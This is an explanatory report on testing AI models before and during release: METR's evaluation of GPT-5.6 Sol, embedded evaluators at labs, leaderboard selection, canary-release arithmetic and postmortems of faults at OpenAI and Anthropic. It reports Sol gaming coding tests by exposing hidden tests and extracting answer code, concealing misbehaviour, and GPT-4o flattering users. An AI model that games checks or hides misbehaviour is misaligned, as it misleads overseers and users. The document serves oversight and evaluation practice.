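METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day OpenAI opened its limited preview. OpenAI had given METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning and received a guide to running the model in Codex's software. METR did not report how long it had to run the tests.

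OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier pilot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that companies in that pilot could withdraw at any point and redact anything not public.

METR wanted to estimate Sol's "50% time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines as how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon does not measure how long the model can run.

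The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
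| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tests can measure reliably |

The figures range from about a day and a half of human work to nearly seven weeks. Counting every cheat as a failure may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the cheats removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

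METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based that judgement instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

A programmer may learn more from the cheating than from the time horizon. In one task, Sol used hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An agent that works this way in a company's repository could make every test pass without fixing the bug. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how much a model cheats, so the rate of cheating in Copilot or another coding tool could be higher or lower.

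METR was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was easy to see. OpenAI had noticed the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour and had told METR, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But a later model that misbehaves less visibly may only have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that evaluators cannot determine whether this has happened by testing a finished model, because they would need deep access to the lab's internal systems.

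METR was also not fully independent of OpenAI. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it did not change any conclusions after their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

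### Evaluators inside the labs

Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models covertly work against their developers, made a similar case for deeper access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It pointed out that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it.

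In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes these evaluators as having access similar to an employee's, so they can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. The first partner Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm. In October, Anthropic added a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

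OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named the research groups Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table shows five of the arrangements.

| Evaluator and host | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the risks of Anthropic's models | Six staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Find out whether models could undermine safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and researchers |
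| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by reward | Intermediate versions of the model and records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI, using Goodfire's software |

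#### How close the access comes to an employee's

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but concluded that the programme did not meet Sam Altman's 12 September pledge of employee-level access. Transluce agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access and will publicly report which requests OpenAI declined.

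Critics objected in particular to the limits on talking to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

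Apollo Research can publish what it hears from OpenAI employees only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential to the pilot.

Under its agreement, Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This is the most important restriction for staged release. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee could learn of a fault in an unreleased model in time to act. Customers would learn nothing from Transluce about that model before its release.

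#### First results and redactions

METR's work at Anthropic has produced the first reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it decides which material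 falls into the categories it may redact.

METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, so readers could see the whole review. They had to take much of the later assessment on trust, although it was better informed.

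These reports cover a company's risks as a whole. A programmer cannot learn from them whether next month's model will write insecure code, and none of the pilots at OpenAI is designed to test that either.

#### Payment and influence

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

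Labs that knew a test's questions could also influence the result by training a model to answer them. As one remedy, Google has run a pilot in which it cannot see the evaluator's prompts, according to Google DeepMind researchers cited in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Evaluators who work inside a lab are better placed to find faults before release, but the lab still decides when to release the model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on a lab's decisions.

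### Anonymous trials and unpublished tests

Labs also test unreleased models on the public without revealing who made them. A lab can enter a model under a code name on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The lab can then see how its model ranks.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised private leaderboard testing before release. It found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

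Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. Suppose a lab enters ten equally good versions of a model, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Fresh votes on the released model would gradually correct the error, but by then readers will have seen the inflated score in launch-day headlines. The leaderboard's operators disputed the paper's analysis.

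Even when nobody has gamed it, a leaderboard score based on people's preferences doesn't show whether a new model version will work in existing products. The May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro led a leaderboard for web apps while developers complained that it had broken their products.

Routing services let developers test models in conditions closer to real programming. In April 2025, OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models through one address, listed two free models called Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha. It later identified them as early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Programmers could connect them to their own editors and agents, so OpenAI could learn how the model performed with unfamiliar tools and messy code, without users' opinions of the company affecting their judgement.

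The programmers could use a strong model for free, but they could not look up its safety tests or judge how its maker would handle their data. OpenRouter warned that both it and the provider logged prompts and answers. Careful companies would have kept confidential code off the service, so the trial probably included few of the large private codebases that businesses later use these models on.

Coding platforms also run their own tests before launch, but GitHub often publishes no scores or benchmark names, as with GPT-6 Astra. Those details would be useful because GitHub can test the model together with Copilot's system prompt and tools, which the lab usually cannot do.

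According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at an October conference that a weaker model with better software around it could outperform a stronger one. GitHub could make its tests far more useful to customers by publishing the tasks, the number of attempts, the model's settings and the failures.

### When results for a preview apply to the GA version

A customer who tests a preview in March wants to know whether the results still hold when the model becomes generally available in May. Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work in financial risk, treat such results as valid only for the model, prompt and configuration tested (*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, 2026). They do not consider similar design or behaviour enough to apply the results to another model.

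They propose running the same task many times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and recording how often each kind of answer occurs. A team can then repeat the exercise after a change and compare the two sets of frequencies. One measure of the difference is the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of answers of kind i before the change and qᵢ the share afterwards. Suppose a preview fixes a bug correctly in 90% of runs, gets it wrong in 6% and refuses in 4%, while the GA version's shares are 84%, 6% and 10%. The shares differ by 6, 0 and 6 percentage points, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measures how much the behaviour has changed, but the team still has to decide whether the extra refusals matter. The method can also miss rare answers.

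If the provider keeps the same weights, preview tests of what the model can do should mostly still hold at general release. METR tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so its estimate, though uncertain, should also apply to the model released publicly in July. Results from tests of what the model refuses are less likely to hold. OpenAI used the preview to adjust Sol's safeguards, so a partner who counted false alarms in June might have counted a different number a few weeks later.

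If the weights change between preview and release, a test of the preview is evidence about a related model, not the released one. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, but the version Meta released ranked far lower. A lab can reduce this problem by having evaluators test more than one version. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo compared GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release versions.

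Results can also go out of date while the model keeps its name and GA label. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT weekly and found that, in a typical category, rates varied more while a single model was in service than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt, other adjustments and changes in what people asked may explain part of this variation. A rate measured in the first week of general availability may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in the tenth.

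Full test results may not be available during the preview. When OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to its partners, it promised a larger set of evaluation results for the broad release. Customers who approve a model based on a preview should therefore record the snapshot, date, settings and tools they used, and ask the provider whether the general availability version uses the same snapshot. If the provider will not answer, customers will have to rerun their tests.

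## How much use a gradual rollout needs to reveal a fault

After pre-release tests, a lab is still unsure how often a fault will occur in ordinary use. The lab can measure this directly in a gradual rollout because real users send the requests. But if the model receives only a small share of traffic, it can take weeks to collect enough conversations to reveal a rare fault.

### How a canary release works

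Suppose a coding platform wants to replace its current model with Alder, the invented model. A canary release would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers choose what to measure and set limits, for example on errors, delays, cost and the share of answers that users reject.
2. They send a random 1% of users to Alder. Another random 1% stay on the old model as a control group.
3. Software compares the two groups over the same hours.
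4. If Alder stays within the limits, the engineers raise its share and compare again. If the evidence is unclear, they hold the share where it is. If Alder exceeds a limit, they return its users to the old model.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix runs canary releases as controlled experiments. Users are assigned to the old or new version at random, so engineers can attribute a difference between the two groups to the software. With language models, both versions also need to run at the same time, because rates of misbehaviour can change from week to week even when the model doesn't change.

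*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) distinguishes canaries from shadow runs and A/B tests. In a shadow run, the new model answers copies of live requests, and engineers record the answers without showing them to users. An A/B test splits users much as a canary does, but measures effects on the business, such as sales.

A shadow run can use all of a service's traffic without exposing anyone to a bad answer, though it may double the computing bill. It cannot show how users would react to the new answers, and engineers cannot let a shadow coding agent change real files. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) therefore places the shadow run between an offline test and a canary, with continued checks on a sample of requests after full release.

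#### What to measure

An average can hide a fault. At Netflix, the average wait for a film to start may stay the same while a few viewers wait much longer.

Wu and Xu found a similar problem when they ran one small open model on different serving software. A version passed their test if the model's word probabilities shifted markedly on at most 15% of prompts. Three versions that used less precise arithmetic passed, with marked shifts on 9.4% to 11.4% of all 500 prompts. Checking only this overall rate would have missed the higher rate, 27.4% to 33.9%, on the 62 prompts where the model was nearly undecided between two next words.

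The best warning sign can also change from one update to the next. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested ways to spot requests that an old model answered correctly but its successor got wrong, using a budget of 10% of requests. After a Qwen update, the new model's confidence caught 40% of these errors on a maths test, while a signal that compared the two versions caught 26.7%. After a Gemma update, confidence caught none of these errors on a coding test, while the comparison caught 29.4%.

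### Recommended shares, waiting times and stopping rules

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends releasing changes to an application's prompt to 5–10% of traffic first and monitoring that traffic for 24 to 48 hours. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) gives 10% as an example for business agents that have already passed an offline test. These figures are practical advice, and neither paper derives them from how rare a fault might be.

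In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) roll out a new model in two stages. The model first gets 20% of traffic, then all of it while the old model stays on standby. Each stage ends once the system has marked a set number of answers right or wrong, so late marks prolong the stage. With the default settings, the two stages last about 3,700 requests, including 1,600 that arrive while the system waits for marks. If the marks do not arrive in time, the system rolls back instead of approving an unchecked model.

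When retraining was cheap, removing their canary improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams. But they tested classifiers that engineers retrain as the data change, so waiting keeps an outdated model in service. A lab loses less by waiting if the language model it is replacing still works well.

A stopping rule sets in advance which results will end the canary. At Netflix, software continually updates a range of plausible differences between the old and new versions. It rejects the new version once the entire range is on the harmful side of zero. It accepts the new version once the range excludes any harm above a tolerance, which engineers set at the largest difference they consider unimportant. Without a tolerance, the canary of a faultless version might never end.

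With this method, Netflix took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped some videos from playing, and 65 seconds to detect a slowdown. Its earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Both faults affected events that Netflix's apps report automatically, but a language model produces no error message when it invents a fact.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

Let *p* be the chance that a conversation contains a fault. The chance that one conversation is free of it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent conversations all are is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

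1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For this to reach 95%, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must fall to 0.05. When *p* is small, that happens at about *n* = 3/*p*.

Williams and colleagues forecast a calculator hacking rate of 1.7 per 100,000 and then observed a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. If each conversation counts as one answer, a canary needs about 8,500 conversations to reveal the behavior at the observed rate and about 176,000 at the forecast rate.

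Detecting that a known fault has become more common takes a different formula. If the old model's rate is *p*₁ and the new one's is *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a doubling from 35.2 to 70.4 faults per 100,000 conversations requires about 67,000 conversations per group. On average, the old model would then produce 24 faults and the new one 47.

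If Alder's platform handles 200,000 conversations a day, a 1% canary gets 2,000 of them and a 5% canary gets 10,000.

| Goal | Conversations with the new model | Days at 1% | Days at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a fault of 35.2 per 100,000 at least once | 8,500 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| See a fault of 1.7 per 100,000 at least once | 176,000 | 88 | 18 |
| Detect a doubling from 35.2 to 70.4 per 100,000 | 67,000 | 33 | 7 |

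Detecting the doubling also requires 67,000 conversations with the old model. Engineers could use all of the old model's traffic as the control rather than a group of equal size, which would cut the number of conversations needed from the canary by about a third or more.

Commey's recommendation would give this service between 10,000 conversations (5% for one day) and 40,000 (10% for two days). That is enough to see the more common fault once, but not enough to detect a doubling in its rate or to have a good chance of seeing the rarer fault.

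By the same formula, the true fault rate could still be as high as 3/10,000, or 30 per 100,000, after 10,000 conversations without a fault. At full traffic, that would mean 60 faults a day.

A canary is better at showing that a forecast was badly wrong. If calculator hacking had occurred at the forecast rate, the chance of three or more cases in 8,500 conversations would have been less than one in 2,000. At the observed rate, the expected number of cases is three. A 5% canary could have exposed the error in about a day, if someone had recognised the cases.

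### Why real canaries need more

The figures in the table hold only if engineers recognise every fault, raise no false alarms and look at the data once, and if each conversation is independent of the others. Real canary releases rarely meet these conditions.

#### Recognising a new fault

People may miss a new kind of fault that appears once in thousands of answers. When Williams and colleagues planned their search for new misbehaviour, they assumed that their audit would reliably find a fault only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds of fault. On those assumptions, even with 700,000 conversations, they could reliably find only faults more common than 2.86 per 100,000.

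A canary needs about 15.7/*p* conversations for a 95% chance that a particular fault appears at least ten times, compared with 3/*p* for at least once. The fault at 35.2 per 100,000 takes about 45,000 conversations, or four and a half days at 5%. The fault at 1.7 per 100,000 takes about 924,000, or three months.

#### False alarms

Suppose an automated detector catches every real fault but also flags 0.1% of sound answers. In 100,000 conversations, it raises about 100 false alarms and either 35 real alarms for the common fault or two for the rare one. If the common fault's rate doubles, total alarms rise from 135 to 170 per 100,000. Detecting that rise takes about 194,000 conversations per group, nearly three times as many as with a detector that raises no false alarms.

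Staff can avoid most of this problem by reading the flagged answers, since a 5% canary would produce only 13 or 14 a day. This would be harder with a less accurate detector. GPT-5.2 mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, and a detector with that false alarm rate would produce more than 500 false alarms a day in the same canary.

Detectors also miss faults. Răduță and colleagues point out that a detector that catches 95% of unsupported answers still misses thousands a month in a busy service.

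#### Repeated looks and many measures

A standard test keeps its 5% false-alarm rate only if engineers run it once. If they run it every hour and stop at the first alarming result, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 canaries in which the old and new versions were identical, testing after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two standard tests wrongly found a difference in 57 and 64 of the 100 canaries. Their own test, which allows for continuous checking, produced no false alarms.

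With this protection, the formulas in their paper give a margin of error of nearly three percentage points after 10,000 observations. That is about twice the margin of a single look, so a canary needs roughly four times as many observations to find the same small difference. It is also far too wide to reveal a fault that affects 35 conversations in 100,000.

Tests based on counts suit rare faults better. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) develops such tests so that engineers can stop a harmful canary release early. If two equal groups use equally good models, each new fault is as likely to come from one group as from the other. A long run of faults from the new model's group therefore suggests that the new model is worse, however rare faults are overall.

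Measuring many things at once also increases false alarms. With twenty independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Engineers can compensate by testing each measure at the 0.25% level, but detecting the doubling then takes about 127,000 conversations per group.

#### Many conversations from one person

Someone who runs into a fault once may keep running into it all week, because the same project or habit triggers it each time. So ten conversations with one person reveal less than one conversation with each of ten people.

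Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of conversations per person and *r* measures how alike one person's conversations are, from 0 to 1. If each person has six conversations and *r* is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5, and the required sample rises from 67,000 conversations to about 100,000.

Because these corrections multiply, detecting the doubling would take about 550,000 conversations per group after accounting for the false alarms, twenty measures and six conversations per person. Collecting that many would take 55 days at a 5% rollout and about nine months at 1%.

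### When early users differ from later ones

The formulas describe only the population from which the sample is drawn. A short canary over-represents frequent users, even if it is random. A person who opens the coding assistant every day will almost certainly appear in a two-day canary, while someone who opens it once a month has about a one in fifteen chance. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that heavy users can make the results of a short test differ noticeably from what happens after full release.

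The difference is larger in a preview, because people choose to join. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares people who began using Microsoft's Bing Copilot at different times and attributes changes in overall use to differences between earlier and later users, not to individuals changing their habits.

A provider can't assume that its early users are young and technically minded. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) found that, among 31 million users of the Chinese travel site Ctrip, older people, women and existing customers were the most likely to adopt the site's AI assistant. With general AI tools, younger people and men are often the more likely adopters. A provider would have to compare its preview users with its own customers to see how they differ.

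#### A fault that the preview could not reveal

Suppose Alder has a fault in COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. In 1% of COBOL conversations, Alder deletes a line that rounds amounts of money. COBOL makes up 2% of the platform's traffic, so the fault affects 20 in every 100,000 conversations overall.

The platform runs a preview and collects 300,000 conversations, but the banks' administrators have left previews switched off and nobody in the preview writes COBOL. The preview therefore has no chance of revealing the fault, even if it collects three million conversations. If the 300,000 conversations resembled the platform's normal traffic, engineers could expect about 60 cases and would be almost certain to see at least one.

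The platform then releases Alder generally, and some banks enable it. A random 1% canary now includes about 40 COBOL conversations a day. The chance of seeing at least one case of the fault is 33% after one day and reaches 95% after seven and a half days. With a 5% canary, it reaches 95% in a day and a half. Engineers who trusted the clean preview might already have raised the share to 100%. If the platform admits individual subscribers first and businesses later, the early canary will miss the fault just as the preview did.

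Checking COBOL separately helps, because 300 COBOL conversations give a 95% chance of seeing the fault. If the platform sent 25% of its COBOL traffic and 1% of its other traffic to Alder, it would have those 300 in about seven hours. This would expose more COBOL programmers to the fault, and the platform would have to weight the results before estimating the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar method for simulations, in which testers oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling. Both methods require someone to suspect the right group beforehand.

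### Faults that no small canary can find

Some harms appear only after the canary has ended. A security hole in generated code may go unnoticed for three months, so a two-stage canary that waited that long at each stage would take at least six months. Graders can count answers that encourage emotional dependence on a chatbot, but a two-day canary is too short to show which users will become dependent over the next year.

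A small canary is also poor at finding deliberate misuse. If 20 of the platform's users intend to misuse Alder, a random 1% canary has an 82% chance of including none of them, and a 5% canary has a 36% chance. Those who are included may wait until more people have access, or until someone publishes a method that works. The number of attacks during the canary is therefore weak evidence of the number after release.

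A gradual rollout cannot practically reveal extremely rare disasters, even without an attacker. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 30 million. At 200,000 conversations a day, reaching that number would take five months of the platform's entire traffic, or 41 years of a 1% canary.

Other faults depend on how many people use the model. Busy servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change the calculations. When Wu and Xu ran prompts in batches of 50 instead of one at a time, the most likely next word changed for 1% of them, although the weights were the same. A canary on lightly loaded servers might therefore behave differently from the model at full load.

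Wider use can also make a harmless behavior dangerous. If Alder tends to recommend one obscure software package, this may cause no trouble when only a few hundred canary users install it. After full release, the package could end up in thousands of companies' products, and anyone who took control of it could attack them all.

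## Faults found after release and how they were found

In most cases that companies have described in detail, users noticed the fault before the provider's measurements confirmed it. The provider had usually tested the change, sometimes on a small share of users. But often the tests measured the wrong thing, or staff were using a different version of the product from the one customers had.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

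On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT for almost a year. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version agreed with people too readily. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had tested the update offline on skills such as maths and coding, and had run safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and a small number of users had received the new version in an A/B test.

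The offline results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease.

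The fault came partly from training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the effect of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

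The A/B test also relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people tend to approve of answers that flatter them, flattery raises both the training score and the test result. Small samples limit a canary release when a fault is rare, but this fault was not rare, and a bigger A/B test would have measured the same misleading signal more precisely.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched early usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI recognised the fault, which its review had missed, in about two days, probably because people could now describe what bothered them instead of only pressing a button.

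OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI added that testers had expressed doubts and that it had overruled them. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would give direct feedback before launch. Volunteers can explain problems that they couldn't describe with a rating, though those who enjoy flattery may not report it.

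### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025 came from three bugs in the infrastructure that runs Claude, not from training a new model. The bugs overlapped for about a week, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Bug | Began | What went wrong | Where | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI | Fix deployed from 4 September |
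| Output corruption | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's API | 2 September |
| Faulty token selection | 25–26 August | The most probable next token sometimes disappeared from consideration | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, on Anthropic's API | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

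The misrouting at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, the way it spreads requests across servers, that sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

More users were affected than those percentages suggest, because a programmer sends many messages. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even at a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests usually went to the same wrong server, so some users had problems for a whole session while others saw nothing unusual.

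Exposure to the bugs also depended on the customer's choice of cloud. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. The other two bugs did not affect either cloud. When Anthropic published its account on 17 September, it had fixed the misrouting on its own services and Vertex AI but was still rolling out the fix on Bedrock.

#### Why it took a month

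Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The first fix for the misrouting came 30 days after the bug began.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, has engineers try the model, and deploys changes to small canary groups first, but none of these checks caught the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that checks only the final answer may miss it. Anthropic also limits engineers' access to customers' conversations, particularly those that customers have not submitted as feedback. This protects privacy, but it kept engineers from seeing many of the bad answers they were trying to explain.

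User reports did not point to a single cause because there were three, which produced different symptoms on different models and services. When complaints spiked on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately link them to that day's load-balancing change. The change had increased the effect of a bug already more than three weeks old, so looking only for new faults in that change could have missed the bug.

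Claude calculates next-token probabilities across several chips. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different parts of the system could identify different tokens as most probable, and the system sometimes dropped the best one. Anthropic found a version of this token selection bug in December 2024 and added a workaround. On 26 August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

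The workaround had also been hiding a second bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For some batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results. The bug could appear or vanish depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

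Customers learned about the faults in stages. On 9 September Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, described two resolved issues and gave their dates. It did not mention the output corruption, which could put Thai characters in answers from Opus 4.1 and which Anthropic had fixed with a rollback a week earlier. Anthropic published the full account of all three bugs on 17 September.

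Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems, since the misrouting could not appear in a test sent directly to a correctly configured server. It also developed tests that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones.

### Complaints about coding tools

The parts that a coding tool adds to a model can fail even when the model works normally. OpenAI and Anthropic have each investigated complaints that their coding agents had got worse, and their findings were rather different.

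#### Codex in October 2025

After OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025, a growing number of people reported that Codex was performing worse. OpenAI saw no immediate sign of this in its main product figures or its employees' own use, but it investigated anyway. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), an account by the Codex team, describes the investigation.

OpenAI changed Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that ran it. It moved its employees to the same setup as outside users and removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on for some people). The team also looked for a statistical link between properties of a request, such as the type of hardware, and whether people kept using Codex.

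OpenAI found several faults in Codex, mostly small. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI took it out of service. A bug in how Codex constrained the model's output made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also lost accuracy when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space, and more people were having such conversations. The team found no single large cause for a steady decline.

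More users were also connecting Codex to many outside tools. Some complaints may therefore have come from more demanding use of an unchanged product, and a provider cannot rule this out from complaints alone.

The investigation seems to have missed a fault that an outside developer, johnzfitch, describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. He traces it to a security change that first shipped in version 0.43 of the command-line tool, on 1 October. OpenAI had run its evaluations on every version from 0.40 onward, including the faulty one. No one reported the fault with enough evidence to fix it until 8 January 2026, 99 days after it shipped, when johnzfitch supplied a way to reproduce it. He dates the fix to the next day. This is his own account, and it doesn't make clear how many users the fault affected.

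#### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's second major episode affected its coding agent, Claude Code, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the products. Programs that called the same Claude models directly through the API were not affected.

| Change | Shipped | Reversed or fixed | Days in use |
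|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| A limit on the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

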